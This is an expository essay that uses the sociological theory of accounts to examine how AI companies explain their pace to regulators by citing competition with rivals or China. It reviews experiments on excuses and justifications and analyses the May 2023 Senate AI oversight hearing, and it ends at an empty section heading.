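# How AI companies use the race to explain themselves to regulators and the public, and when audiences accept it

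## What an account is, and how a race claim becomes one

Several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies warn that the systems they build could do enormous harm. Legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens have asked them why they build these systems anyway, and lawmakers who propose safety rules ask why the companies should be exempt. Companies often answer both questions with a *race claim*, a statement that a company must go fast, or must not face restrictions, because a rival company or a country such as China would otherwise get ahead. Since 2023 companies have made race claims in hearings before the US Senate, in written requests to the White House, in revisions of their own safety pledges and in disputes over the sale of advanced chips to China.

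Much of the argument about race claims is over whether there is a race, who leads it, and whether anyone in it could slow down. One can also ask what companies achieve by making a race claim when somebody questions them, and why some listeners accept it while others keep questioning. Sociologists have studied such explanations as *accounts* for more than half a century. *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) defines an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior", whether the behavior is the speaker's own or another person's. Calling a race claim an account leaves open whether it is true and whether the executive who makes it believes it. Listeners may reject a sincere account, or accept a cynical one because the story is familiar.

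### What calls for an account

Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman started from the question of how society is possible at all, which sociologists trace to Thomas Hobbes. They looked for part of the answer in small acts of talk. People constantly fail to do what others expect of them, and an unexplained failure can grow into a quarrel. By giving an account, the person who failed bridges the gap between the expectation and the act, and the relationship can go on. Max Weber had earlier defined a motive as a complex of meaning that seems, to the actor or to an observer, an adequate ground for the conduct. The observer matters here because an account has to seem adequate to somebody, and that person has their own standards.

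Routine conduct does not need an account. Scott and Lyman note that in 1960s America, nobody asked married people why they slept together or why they supported a home and children, and anyone who insisted on asking would be thought to be joking or unwell. The question about home and children would have made sense among the Nayars of Malabar, in southern India, where marriage did not carry the same duties. Whether conduct needs explaining therefore depends on the *background expectations* of the people present, meaning what they take for granted.

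Competition between firms is normally routine in this sense. Nobody asks a shoe manufacturer to explain why it wants to reach the shops before its rivals. People do ask AI companies to explain why they compete, partly because of the companies' own statements. Audiences assume that people do not build what they believe to be catastrophic, so when a company calls its own product potentially catastrophic, its conduct looks odd and someone asks about it.

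A company can be asked to explain something it failed to do, such as running a promised safety test, as well as something it did, such as releasing a risky product. In *Accounts*, Cody and Dunn describe the inquiry that prompts an account as a request to explain either inappropriate or unexpected behavior or the absence of expected behavior. They add that people sometimes volunteer an account before anyone asks, because they have noticed that one is called for.

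Accounts differ from *explanations*, which concern events where nobody suspects impropriety and the relationship is not at stake. The same words can be either, depending on the situation. If an executive tells investors that a rival's spending has shaped the firm's plans, and none of them finds the plans improper, he has given an explanation. The same sentence is an account when he says it to a committee that has just asked him why the firm did not wait.

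### Excuses and justifications

Scott and Lyman divided accounts into two types, following the philosopher J. L. Austin. In an *excuse*, the speaker admits the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. In a *justification*, the speaker takes responsibility but denies that the act was bad in the circumstances. Their example is a soldier who has killed in combat. He justifies the killing if he says the dead were enemies and deserved it. He excuses it if he agrees that killing is wrong but says he was under orders.

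They describe four common forms of excuse, as illustrations and not as a complete list. The plea of *accident* points to hazards that everyone recognizes. It succeeds because accidents are rare in any one life, and listeners have a rough sense of how often they happen. A man who blames the traffic every morning soon finds that nobody believes him. An AI company that blames a single failure on an accident can benefit from the same tolerance, but that tolerance shrinks with each further failure.

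*Defeasibility*, a term from law, covers pleas that concern the mental side of an act. Everyone agrees that an action involves knowledge and will, so a speaker can say that he lacked information, that somebody misled him, that he did not foresee how grave the result would be, or that he was not free. He can also plead drunkenness or insanity. Listeners are reluctant to accept a plea of ignorance because they normally credit each other with some foresight, especially when they know each other well. Companies that have published warnings about their own technology can therefore hardly plead ignorance, which leaves the plea that they were not free, and a race claim can serve as that plea.

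Scott and Lyman treat the appeal to *biological drives*, such as the commonplace that men cannot help themselves, as one of a wider family of appeals to fate. In *Organizational Accounts*, Smith and Asher (1980) extended the theory from persons to organizations. Their organizational version of this appeal is the assumption that bureaucracies are naturally large and full of paperwork, so clients must live with it. The statement that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does takes the same form. Finally, in *scapegoating*, speakers present their conduct as a response to what somebody else did or is. A company scapegoats if it says that it hurried only because a rival hurried.

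Someone who justifies an act claims that it has a positive value that someone else denies. The speaker grants that such acts are generally wrong but holds that this occasion permitted or even required one, as a defendant does when pleading self-defense. Four of the six forms of justification that Scott and Lyman describe come from the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who had written about how juvenile delinquents neutralize blame. The organizational examples in the table come from Smith and Asher.

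| Form of justification | What the speaker claims | An organization's version |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of injury | Nobody who matters came to harm, or the harm was trivial | An airline tells environmentalists that jet noise is at acceptable levels |
| Denial of the victim | The injured party deserved it | Chicago's police say that the demonstrators at the 1968 Democratic convention had no business in the city |
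| Condemnation of the condemners | Others do the same or worse and nobody condemns them | A company officer tells a Senate committee that large bribes to foreign officials are standard practice |
| Appeal to loyalties | The act served people to whom the speaker owes allegiance | The Central Intelligence Agency defends a cover-up of its agents' crimes as a matter of national security |
| Sad tale | A dismal past, selectively told, explains the present | School superintendents who graduate uneducated students describe their school's misfortunes |
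| Self-fulfillment | The act enriches the person or the group | A company that stands accused of exploiting workers through picnics and bowling leagues says that these help morale |

Race claims draw most naturally on the appeal to loyalties, in which a company claims to act out of loyalty to the nation or the democratic world, and on the condemnation of the condemners, in which it complains that critics hold it to a standard they do not apply to its rivals.

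### One sentence, read both ways

The claim "if we stop, a less careful rival gets there first" can serve as an excuse. The speaker concedes that it would be better if nobody built the technology yet, or if everybody built it more slowly. But he argues that his company cannot bear the full blame, because the technology will arrive on roughly the same date whether or not the company takes part. This excuse combines a plea of constrained will with some scapegoating of the rival.

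As a justification, the sentence rests on a claim about outcomes. The company could stop but has decided not to, arguing that someone will be first, that the world is better off if the first is careful, and that this company is more careful than the others. If so, building is the right thing to do, and the company would deserve criticism if it stayed out.

Much of the difference depends on the words "less careful". Without them, the sentence is closer to an excuse, because any rival is enough to show that restraint is futile. When the speaker stresses them, it is closer to a justification, which fails if the rival is equally careful. A listener who hears an excuse should ask how much the company would lose by slowing down and whether the technology would arrive anyway. A listener who hears a justification should ask what the company does more carefully than its competitors and whether being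 first would let it influence what happens next. A speaker can consistently take both positions if he thinks his company cannot affect whether the technology arrives but can influence who introduces it, though he then needs evidence for each.

The readings also differ in the remedy they suggest. If rivals compel a company to hurry, a rule that binds the company and its rivals would remove the pressure, and a legislator who accepts the excuse can offer to write one. A company that thinks its own lead is good has no such reason to welcome the rule. The rival's identity matters too, because a national legislature can bind domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Offering a common rule is therefore a much weaker answer to a company that cites competition with China than to one that cites a domestic rival.

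Scott and Lyman point out in a footnote that an appeal to loyalty can be a justification or an excuse. Someone who says he acted for the sake of people he owes allegiance to is justifying the act. If he says he acted under their domination, or because they would have harmed him had he refused, he is making an excuse. By Scott and Lyman's test, an account is an excuse if the speaker admits the act was bad but denies that he alone is responsible. "We owe it to our country to stay ahead" is therefore a justification. "Our investors would have replaced us if we had paused" is an excuse, provided the speaker concedes that pausing would have been better.

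In practice, speakers often leave that concession vague. The criminal defense of duress shows how blurred the line is between admitting a wrong and defending the act. A person who acted under threat may admit that he did something bad and still argue that anyone can understand why and that no one should punish him. Many race claims are similar. The speaker asks for understanding, and each listener can take the claim as an admission or as a defense of the conduct.

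### When listeners honor an account

Scott and Lyman call an account *honored* when listeners accept it, and honoring it restores the equilibrium of the relationship. A brief excuse is usually enough for a small slip, but in harder cases much depends on the social circle. A drug user may justify himself among bohemians and fail in court, and relatives forgive what strangers would not. Many circles excuse a person who did not know the rule he broke, but judges reject that plea outright because everybody would make it. Bereaved parents may likewise reject a race claim that sounds like common sense at a technology conference.

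Background expectations matter even more. If a dejected person says that he has trouble at home, listeners accept it, since everyone knows that such trouble makes people dejected. Scott and Lyman observe that the same answer fits many questions, such as why someone drinks or has never married, and that it works even for a speaker who does not believe it. Listeners can hardly say that they fail to understand, so they stop asking. In business, competition can likewise explain why a company released a product early, published so little about it, opposes a bill or loosened a promise. Because the answer fits so many questions, it is convenient for the speaker, but the listener learns rather little about any one of them.

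Expectations can also work against the speaker. In Scott and Lyman's example, a millionaire explains his low spirits by saying he is a failure, which baffles people because they assume millionaires are not failures. The leading company in a market takes a similar risk when it says it is about to fall behind.

Whether an account is accepted also depends on its style and the speaker's appearance. Scott and Lyman borrowed a scale of five styles from the linguist Martin Joos: intimate, casual, consultative, formal and frozen. In the intimate style, a single word between spouses can be a complete account. Strangers use the frozen style across a barrier and often prepare what they say in advance. If a speaker picks the wrong style, the listener can object to the style without addressing the content. Children who use obscenities to explain that they fought in self-defense may be punished for the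 language instead of the fight. Appearance can also discredit a good account, as when a daughter comes home late and blames a long film, but her mother notices how agitated she is. A company's visible conduct can probably discredit its account in the same way. An executive who says he regrets the race and then advertises his company's lead makes the regret harder to believe.

Society allows an executioner to be committed to his work, in the sense that he does it reliably, but not attached to it. If he admits that killing attracts him, people will reject his account. Executives who describe their own technology as dangerous face a similar constraint. They can acceptably say "Someone has to do it, and we take it seriously," but adding "It is the most exciting thing I can imagine" weakens the plea of necessity, even though it may be equally honest.

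Listeners refuse accounts on two main grounds. An account is *illegitimate* if the event is too serious for it, or if the listeners' circle does not accept the motive. Carelessness may excuse the drowning of a pet turtle but not the death of a baby. Similarly, "our rivals would have released theirs first" might be accepted for a product full of errors but fail completely after a disaster. An account is *unreasonable* if it conflicts with what listeners think "everyone knows". Scott and Lyman's example is a secretary who explained that she had put her arm into a lit stove because voices told her to, and who was committed to an institution because of that explanation. Few race claims are that unreasonable, but a listener who sees no race, or who thinks the supposed rival is years behind, will think the claim explains nothing.

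Equilibrium is hard to observe in a public exchange, so a student of race claims needs visible signs of acceptance. The audience may stop pressing the question, repeat the explanation as its own, or grant what the speaker asked for. These signs differ in strength. A senator may stop pressing because his time has run out. Scott and Lyman also note that listeners let dubious statements pass to keep a gathering pleasant or to keep an informative speaker talking, and a committee that needs a technical witness has both reasons. Repeating the explanation unprompted is better evidence of belief. Granting a request has the largest consequences, but the audience may do it for reasons unrelated to the race. Social psychologists have tested some conditions of acceptance experimentally.

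### Ways of avoiding an account

Some people never have to explain themselves. Military officers, for instance, owe their subordinates no account because rank keeps the question from coming up. Others avoid answering with one of three strategies that Scott and Lyman call *meta-accounts*.

In *mystification*, the speaker admits that he has not met expectations and says that there are reasons, but that he cannot give them. The simplest form is "it's a long story". In a more elaborate form, he suggests that secret facts would explain everything. Doctors, lawyers and spies are among those well placed to do this. An official or executive also does it when he says that people who had seen the classified briefings would understand why the country cannot slow down. The briefings may well support what he implies, but his listeners cannot examine them and can only decide whether to trust him.

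*Referral* sends the questioner to someone else. Patients refer questions about their behavior to the doctor, and subordinates refer them to a superior. A company asked about its pace does the same if it says that national strategy is for the government to decide.

In *identity switching*, the speaker rejects the role in which the listener has addressed him and answers in another. In Scott and Lyman's example, set in a Mexican household, a husband comes home after a night out and his wife asks where he has been. He says that is none of a wife's business. She then speaks as a mother, asking what kind of father he is, and he replies that he is a man and she is a woman. An AI company can speak as a business with shareholders, a research laboratory, a guardian of public safety or a national asset. Asked as a manufacturer why it did not test a product longer, it can reply as a national asset.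 Each switch raises doubts about how seriously the speaker took the earlier role, on which an earlier account may have depended. A company that won tolerance as a careful laboratory may need a further account when it starts to speak as a competitor.

### From conversation to organizations

Scott and Lyman were thinking mainly of face-to-face talk, but they observed that organizations routinely supply accounts to their members and clients. A clerk who says he is following the rules sounds at least sensible, because everyone knows that people follow rules. They saw the limits of that plea in the Nazi war crimes trials. Scholars have since applied the approach to official testimony. In *Bill and Monica*, Locke examined President Bill Clinton's grand jury testimony about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and how the way he told the story handled doubts about his motives and credibility and,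 indirectly, his fitness for office.

Race claims stretch the theory in several places. One is that the speaker is an organization, and organizations plan their accounts. Smith and Asher describe how officers assess a crisis, choose a type of account, a style and a medium, publish the result and watch the response. If the audience honors the account, the officers may conclude that no further action is needed. If the audience refuses it, they rework it, sometimes many times. They can also choose to give no account, since an audience can later use whatever the organization disclosed against it. Smith and Asher contend that only audiences with power over an organization's existence are likely to receive accounts at all. They support all this with illustrations rather than systematic data, so their claims are better treated as sensible expectations than as findings.

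It is also unclear who the actor is. A person who says he was not free is talking about his own will, but when a company says it cannot stop, the compulsion might lie with its investors, board, staff or chief executive's ambitions. A listener can reasonably ask which of them could not do otherwise.

A further difficulty is that an account ordinarily explains something that has already happened, while many race claims concern future conduct. The sociologists John Hewitt and Randall Stokes introduced the term *disclaimer* in 1975 for a statement that tries to make a future act unproblematic before it occurs. A speaker may hedge by presenting a policy as an experiment that might fail, or ask the audience to suspend judgment and hear them out before getting angry. Smith and Asher give a corporate case that is very close to the race claim. A gas company's spokesman tells a Senate committee that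 the company will have to bend a few "minor" safety rules to ensure enough fuel. He names the rule and the breach and asks for forbearance in advance, arguing that the public would otherwise go without something it needs. Many requests for relief from AI regulation follow this outline, with technological leadership in place of fuel. In these cases no one has yet reproached the company for a particular act, but the proposed rule serves as the reproach because lawmakers propose it on the assumption that the conduct would be improper.

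A company speaks to several audiences at once. Smith and Asher note that a business reports a fall in profits differently to investors, customers, competitors, union officials and junior staff, who have different expectations and degrees of power over it. A person in conversation can tailor an account to the listener with little risk, but a public company's statements spread beyond their intended audience. A race claim that sounds like reluctant necessity to a senator may sound like a promise of market leadership to a shareholder.

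### Accounts that the questioner supplies

Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017) argue in *Cooperative Accounts* that people often build an account together, contrary to the usual picture in which one side asks, the other answers, and the first judges. A *cooperative account* is a friendly explanation that one person offers on behalf of another whose conduct is in question. Its hostile counterpart, such as "you must be crazy", leaves the offender no dignified way out.

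Their best example comes from fieldwork among game wardens in Virginia. A hunter dragged a freshly killed deer onto a road where wardens were setting up a checkpoint. The deer had no tag, which suggested poaching. The warden who spoke to him stayed amiable and told him that the first thing he had to remember was to tag his deer. The word "remember" suggested an excuse, that he had forgotten, and the hunter took it up at once, adding details about the long drag and the warm day. The warden let him keep the deer but still gave him a citation, which shows that accepting an explanation does not have to mean waiving the penalty.

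Poulson and colleagues suggest three motives for offering such help. It may be part of an exchange that benefits both sides, and the wardens said they wanted to save time and stay safe among armed men. The stronger party may use it to control the weaker, steering them toward a desired answer. Or it may come from sympathy. Poulson and colleagues expect more cooperative accounts where people value their future relationship, and they expect powerful people to be better able to offer accounts and to amend or reject those offered to them. They left these propositions for future research to test, but the ideas are still useful for interpreting a hearing. A senator who opens with "I understand that you can't simply stop, because China won't" has supplied the witness's answer. He may want to keep on good terms with an important industry, or he may believe it himself.

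A legislator's use of the race claim in his own voice is an ambiguous sign of acceptance. The company may have persuaded him, or he may have already held the view and the company adopted it from him. Often the only clue is who made the claim first.

### Four questions for any case

The standard sequence of call, offer, and honoring or rejection, with the political outcome added, yields four questions that make very different episodes comparable.

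1. What did someone challenge? It may be a past act, an omission, a broken promise or, where the company wants relief from a rule, conduct that has not yet taken place. It also matters who raised the challenge, and whether that person had any power over the company.
2. What did the company offer? The race claim may be an excuse, a justification or an unclear mixture, and the company may have avoided an account altogether. The rival that it named belongs to the answer, as does any sign that the questioner supplied the explanation first.
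3. What did the audience do with it? It may have stopped asking, adopted the explanation, granted the request, or refused the account as too light for the event or as contrary to what it took to be common knowledge. Different audiences for the same claim can respond in different ways.
4. What policy followed? A bill may fail for lack of time, and an export license may follow from a trade negotiation. If a legislature spares companies a rule after hearing a race claim, the order of events alone does not establish that the claim moved it.

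## What experiments show about which accounts people accept

Psychologists, political scientists and management researchers have tested which accounts people accept. They usually describe a misdeed, vary the explanation that follows, and ask readers what they think of the person who gave it. For claims about the AI race, the most useful comparison is between excuses and justifications, because companies often leave it unclear which they are offering. The results of that comparison conflict, probably because the studies differ in who is speaking and what the speaker did.

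Smith and Asher cite an early study, "The Honoring of Accounts" (Blumstein and colleagues, 1974), together with Scott and Lyman and the sociologist Erving Goffman, for the view that whether an audience accepts an account depends on the offender's moral worth, penitence and status relative to the audience, and on how bad the offense was. They cite the three works jointly and don't say which condition matters most.

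### Excuses against justifications

For *Accounts Offered For Unethical Research Practices* (1988), Riordan, Marlin and Gidwani mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of psychologists. Each respondent read about a fictitious researcher who had either plagiarized a paper or fabricated data, then read a quotation in which he excused, justified or denied what he had done. The respondents then judged his character, the act and the appropriate sanctions. They rated the act and his character most favorably when he denied it and least favorably when he justified it.

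These psychologists were judging a breach of their own profession's rules, and accepting a justification would have meant agreeing that fabricating data is sometimes right. A denial is easier to accept, because readers who believe it see no wrongdoing to condemn. AI companies can seldom deny their pace in this way, since they announce their releases and spending themselves.

*To justify or excuse?* (2003), Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, also found that excuses worked better than justifications. Explanations strongly affected how fairly people thought they had been treated and whether they then cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the outcome was unfavorable and when the situation involved people's practical interests, relationships or moral values.

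The three researchers used *fairness theory*, which holds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. The injured person considers whether he would have been better off otherwise, whether the other party could have acted differently, and whether it should have. PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the meta-analysis, explains Shaw's reasoning for why excuses work better. A good excuse shows that no other action was feasible, so the listener has no alternative to hold against the speaker. When the speaker offers a justification instead, the listener can still see another course of action and may decide that the speaker's goal was not worth it.

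The same reasoning applies fairly directly to race claims. If an executive persuades a committee that slowing down was impossible, its members have no better option to compare with what the company did. If he says the company chose to lead for the sake of the democratic world, they can weigh that benefit against the danger and disagree with him. But the excuse that slowing down was impossible fails if the company had even one feasible alternative, so a senator can challenge it by asking whether the company could have spent another month on testing.

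A weak explanation may be worse than none, according to PLANSPONSOR, and excuses work badly in some situations, including when someone has broken a moral standard, such as a boss who takes credit for a subordinate's idea. In *Explanations*, a paper on how firms recover from service failures, apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was good.

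Excuses can also harm speakers in ways that ratings of blame don't measure. In *Account Episodes in Organizations*, Braaten, Cody and DeTienne found that excuses cleared speakers of blame but harmed their image. The harm could be large for an AI company, because if it says that rivals leave it no choice about when to release a model, listeners have reason to doubt its promise to stop when a model turns out to be dangerous.

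### Officials who answer to voters

In experiments about politicians, the two types mostly rank in the opposite order. In *Avoiding Blame* (1990), the political scientist Kathleen McGraw told subjects about a hypothetical assemblyman who had voted for a budget bill they disliked. She then tested twelve explanations for his vote, which she chose as fairly typical of what officials say in such predicaments. Each subject judged three of them as if they were independent. McGraw admitted that this design was less than ideal, and she replicated the basic results with subjects who judged one explanation each.

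Accounts were effective whether they pointed to past or future outcomes. That is mildly encouraging for race claims, which nearly always concern a future in which somebody else has won. Reactions did not differ significantly by the subjects' sex, ideology or party. This is weaker evidence of cross-party appeal than it may seem, because subjects knew nothing about the assemblyman except his vote and so had little reason to react along party lines.

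McGraw's *Managing Blame* (1991) then examined how satisfied people were with various excuses and justifications and how the accounts changed their view of the official. Robison's *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (2022) summarizes McGraw's two papers as showing that justifications tend to work better than excuses or denials. It adds that the audience has to find the justification satisfactory, and cites Peterson and Simonovits (2017) as contrary evidence.

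Miller and Reeves report a related result in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* In their survey experiments with stylized and real crises, leaders who claimed the blame got better ratings for leadership and honesty. A likely reason is that voters elect officials to make choices, so an official who says he had no choice suggests that he was not doing the job, even if he escapes some blame for the decision.

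Robison argues that earlier researchers left out something that politicians often face, an opponent who offers a different explanation of their motives. He ran three survey experiments and registered his hypotheses in advance:

- In the first, 1,816 people read about an unnamed state legislator who had voted for a budget amendment that cut education spending in his own district.
- In the second, 1,611 people formed an impression of a fictional legislator and judged him again after learning that he had backed a change in regulation that raised electricity costs.
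- In the third, 1,214 people read about real senators. Kirsten Gillibrand had moved from supporting gun rights to supporting stronger gun control, and Bob Corker had moved from opposing to supporting the Republican tax cuts.

Politicians often got better ratings when they justified themselves. The benefit disappeared when another speaker suggested an ulterior motive for the same act. Credible critics did more damage, but even those with low credibility undermined the explanation. Members of the politician's own party were often willing to reject it. Robison attributes this to suspicion, arguing that people take the time to compare rival explanations when they have reason to suspect a hidden motive, and that many already believe politicians put themselves first.

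Race claims are easy to attack as self-interested, because the company that must hurry to beat its rivals also profits if it beats them. A critic can grant that the race exists and still say that the company is racing for the money. The same race claim would therefore probably do worse in a hearing where another witness has just talked about the company's revenue than in an interview where nobody mentions it.

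### How organizations and their defenders explain themselves

Research published in 1994 on the California cattle industry is closer to the case of a company under public scrutiny. It examined the accounts that industry spokespersons gave after controversial events. They either acknowledged the problem or denied it, and they referred either to technical features of the organization or to *institutionalized* ones, meaning structures and practices that people widely accept as proper. Acknowledgments protected the industry's legitimacy better than denials, and references to institutionalized features protected it better than references to technical ones. Accounts that combined acknowledgment with institutionalized features worked better than accounts with only one of these. The effect seemed to depend on how audiences saw the controversy, how much they knew about the subject, and what response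 they expected.

The psychologists in 1988 preferred denials, and the difference may come from how certain each audience was that the act had taken place. Someone who reads that a researcher has plagiarized may wonder whether the accusation is true. The public already knows about a controversy over an industry, so a denial can make the industry look evasive.

Many race claims have the same form as the accounts that worked for the cattle industry. The company acknowledges that the technology is dangerous, then appeals to something the audience already respects, such as national security or free competition. Few listeners could assess a technical defense, such as a description of a model's output filters.

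Defenders of a disputed practice may also choose their account for reasons other than its effect on the audience. *Public accounts* (2007) is a content analysis of letters to newspaper editors defending sports teams' use of Native American symbols. Most of the writers justified the practice instead of excusing it. They denied that it injured anyone, asserted its benefits, claimed authority or rejected the challenge outright. The analysis did not measure whether readers accepted these justifications.

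The letter writers had good reason to avoid excuses, because they wanted the practice to continue and making an excuse would have meant conceding that it was bad. An AI company that wants to keep building is in the same position, so it may offer a justification even to an audience that would respond better to an excuse.

### Reproach in everyday conversation

Most subjects in these experiments judged written accounts rather than dealing with someone in person. *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (2024) uses recordings of real interactions in American English and Italian. Stivers, Rossi and their colleagues looked for moments when someone broke a conversational rule or preference, for instance by ignoring a question or refusing an invitation, and collected 103 such breaches from 44 interactions. When people explained the breach at the time, they were reproached in 7 of 34 cases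 (21%). When they gave no explanation, they were reproached in 55 of 69 cases (80%). Because the researchers deliberately sought out reproaches, these figures do not show how often people reproach one another in general.

The accounts that succeeded were typically specific and pointed to circumstances outside the speaker, such as work or an earlier commitment. The most common failure was some version of "I don't want to". In one Italian recording, Sofia asks her boyfriend Furio to help clean sardines for her family's dinner. He declines, then says he thinks he has things to do that afternoon. When she asks what things, he says he doesn't remember, and she tells him that it is just an excuse not to come.

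Every race claim points to a rival outside the speaker, whether named or implied. Race claims vary much more in how specific they are. "Somebody will build it anyway" is about as informative as Furio's answer. A company that names the competitor, the product and the expected date gives listeners details they can check, which should help the company unless those details turn out to be wrong.

People reproached breaches of firm norms somewhat more often (15 of 20 cases) than breaches of milder preferences (47 of 83), but the difference is not statistically significant, and every offense in the collection was minor. Persistence had a clearer effect. People tended to answer a single breach mildly, with a nudge such as "your turn" or a request to confirm, but they more often directly challenged or admonished those who repeated a breach or kept it up. When the news anchor Anderson Cooper kept evading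 the talk show host Stephen Colbert's questions about forthcoming congressional hearings, Colbert told him that he was a newsman and should report. Colbert was objecting both to the evasion and to its mismatch with Cooper's role. A company that calls itself a safety laboratory could likewise be rebuked for conduct that doesn't fit that role.

### What to expect of race claims

None of these studies tested a race claim. Most asked people with no stake to read a short description of something one person had already done, then rate that person. A senator, by contrast, hears from a corporation about what it plans to do next, has voters and donors to consider, and can write a law. Ratings are also a poor guide to what policymakers grant. A policymaker may think well of an executive and still vote to regulate his company, just as the Virginia game warden accepted the hunter's excuse and still gave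 him a citation.

With that caution, the studies suggest the following predictions.

| What varies | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse or justification, from a firm under pressure | "We could not slow down" does better than "we were right not to", if listeners see no feasible alternative | *To justify or excuse?*; *Explanations* |
| Excuse or justification, from someone whom listeners expect to lead | Taking responsibility for the pace does better than pleading compulsion | McGraw; Miller and Reeves |
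| Severity | Justifications fail after a grave wrong | Riordan and colleagues |
| Repetition | Listeners press harder when the company repeats the conduct | *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* |
| Detail | A named rival and a date do better than "someone else" | *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* |
| A critic who alleges a profit motive | The claim loses its benefit, even if listeners distrust the critic | Robison |
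| Appeal to an accepted institution | Admitting the danger and invoking national security does better than a technical defense | The cattle industry research |

The predictions about excuses and justifications conflict whenever an audience sees a company as both a business and a national champion. The speaker's perceived role may determine which prediction holds, but none of these studies varied that role while keeping the words the same.

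The evidence on severity is mixed too. *To justify or excuse?* found that explanations helped more after unfavorable outcomes, but the psychologists whom Riordan and colleagues questioned were harshest on people who justified a serious offense. After a grave incident, people will probably want an explanation more but accept fewer kinds. A company that had justified its speed beforehand might do better to say it had no choice, or to apologize without mentioning the race.

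A good reputation could make a company's account easier or harder to accept. Smith and Asher expect people to accept an account more readily from someone they consider morally worthy. *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* reviews research on stand-up comedians, which found that performers whose peers saw them as committed to the group's norms had some protection from accusations of joke theft. Other work in the same review suggests that people with good reputations can be punished more harshly when a long gap between their public commitments and private conduct comes to light. A company known for caution may therefore get a sympathetic hearing when it first cites the race. If it later cites the race to explain a broken safety promise, it may be judged more harshly than a reckless competitor would be.

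## The US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both said that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Executives of the leading companies testified to people who could write laws about them, so the transcripts are useful for studying claims about an AI race and how legislators received them. Senators made many of these claims themselves, often while asking for regulation.

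### What senators asked Sam Altman to explain

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified at the first hearing on 16 May 2023. Christina Montgomery of IBM also testified, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI systems. The official record is the May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

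Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested a milder reading, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus said that jobs were surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not said what was. When Blumenthal returned to him, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this was why he and his colleagues had started the company.

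Blumenthal's suggestion was close to a cooperative account, since it gave Altman an easier warning to explain. Similarly, a study of traffic police cited by Poulson and colleagues found that drivers tended to justify their speeding when officers suggested a justification.

Senators asked why companies wanted to be regulated, but none followed up by asking why a person with that fear would build the technology. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation, and he asked Montgomery, "can you explain the difference in thinking from the past and now?" Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman, "why are you so willing to have an agency?" These senators evidently expected companies to resist rules, and they seem to have been less surprised that a company would build something it calls dangerous.

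Altman told Graham that OpenAI had been open about the downsides of AI as well as the upsides, and that this was why it wanted an agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away.
- Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
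- Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which AI models should require a license. Altman said that the amount of computing used to train a model would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the threshold on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He proposed lighter rules for smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023.

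Senator Chris Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough and whether it would help to train models on explicit values. Altman said he would first explain "why we deploy at all", which Coons had not directly asked. He said that people benefited from the tools and that gradual release gave institutions time to understand the technology while it was still weak. Building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, he said, "would not go well". Altman justified OpenAI's releases here without mentioning a rival. He compared gradual release only with sudden release and left out the option of not building the system.

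Hawley asked Altman the most direct question, "Would you pause any further development for 6 months or longer?" About 27,000 people, including Marcus, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Altman did not make a race claim in reply, although the question gave him an ideal opening for one. He said that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4 and was not yet training its successor. He also said that safety standards mattered more than a set length of time, and that he saw no danger that would justify stopping now, though he expected that one day there would be. Hawley then asked whether he was comfortable with everything the hearing had discussed, and moved on to Montgomery.

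### Who brought up the race

Blumenthal made the race argument a few minutes later, saying that "the world won't wait," that scientists elsewhere would not pause, and that adversaries were moving ahead. He wanted safeguards but said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". Senator Cory Booker agreed that nobody would pause, because no existing body could enforce one. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, called a pause unrealistic. He said the country needed research to keep pace with foreign rivals, and distinguished this from releasing products to 100 million people at once.

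Altman had made one race claim earlier in the hearing, when Senator Peter Welch, who favored a new agency, asked about its possible "perils". Altman said one peril was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and another was a burden that OpenAI could carry but a small company could not. He did not oppose Welch's proposal. Welch did not give up the idea of licensing, and just afterwards he compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a license. Altman called the analogy great.

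The order of speakers gives little support to the idea that senators got the idea of an AI race from the companies. Hawley mentioned AI development in China and "the countries of our adversaries" in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Altman then said in his opening statement that US leadership was critical if powerful AI was to develop with democratic values. Graham raised China again, to argue that international controls would fail if they left it out. But Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned earlier private conversations with Altman, which are not in the transcript, and an executive may have made a race claim in one of them.

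The senators accepted Altman's explanation of why he wanted rules. Robison's experiments suggest that an explanation loses its benefit when somebody alleges a selfish motive, and Marcus had alleged one in his opening statement, saying that the sums of money were enormous and that OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft. Several things weakened that suspicion. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and Booker had him explain its nonprofit origins. Marcus himself, sitting next to Altman, remarked that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Blumenthal closed the hearing by contrasting the witnesses with industries that favor rules in general but oppose every specific one, and said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part.

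### Two claims that sound alike

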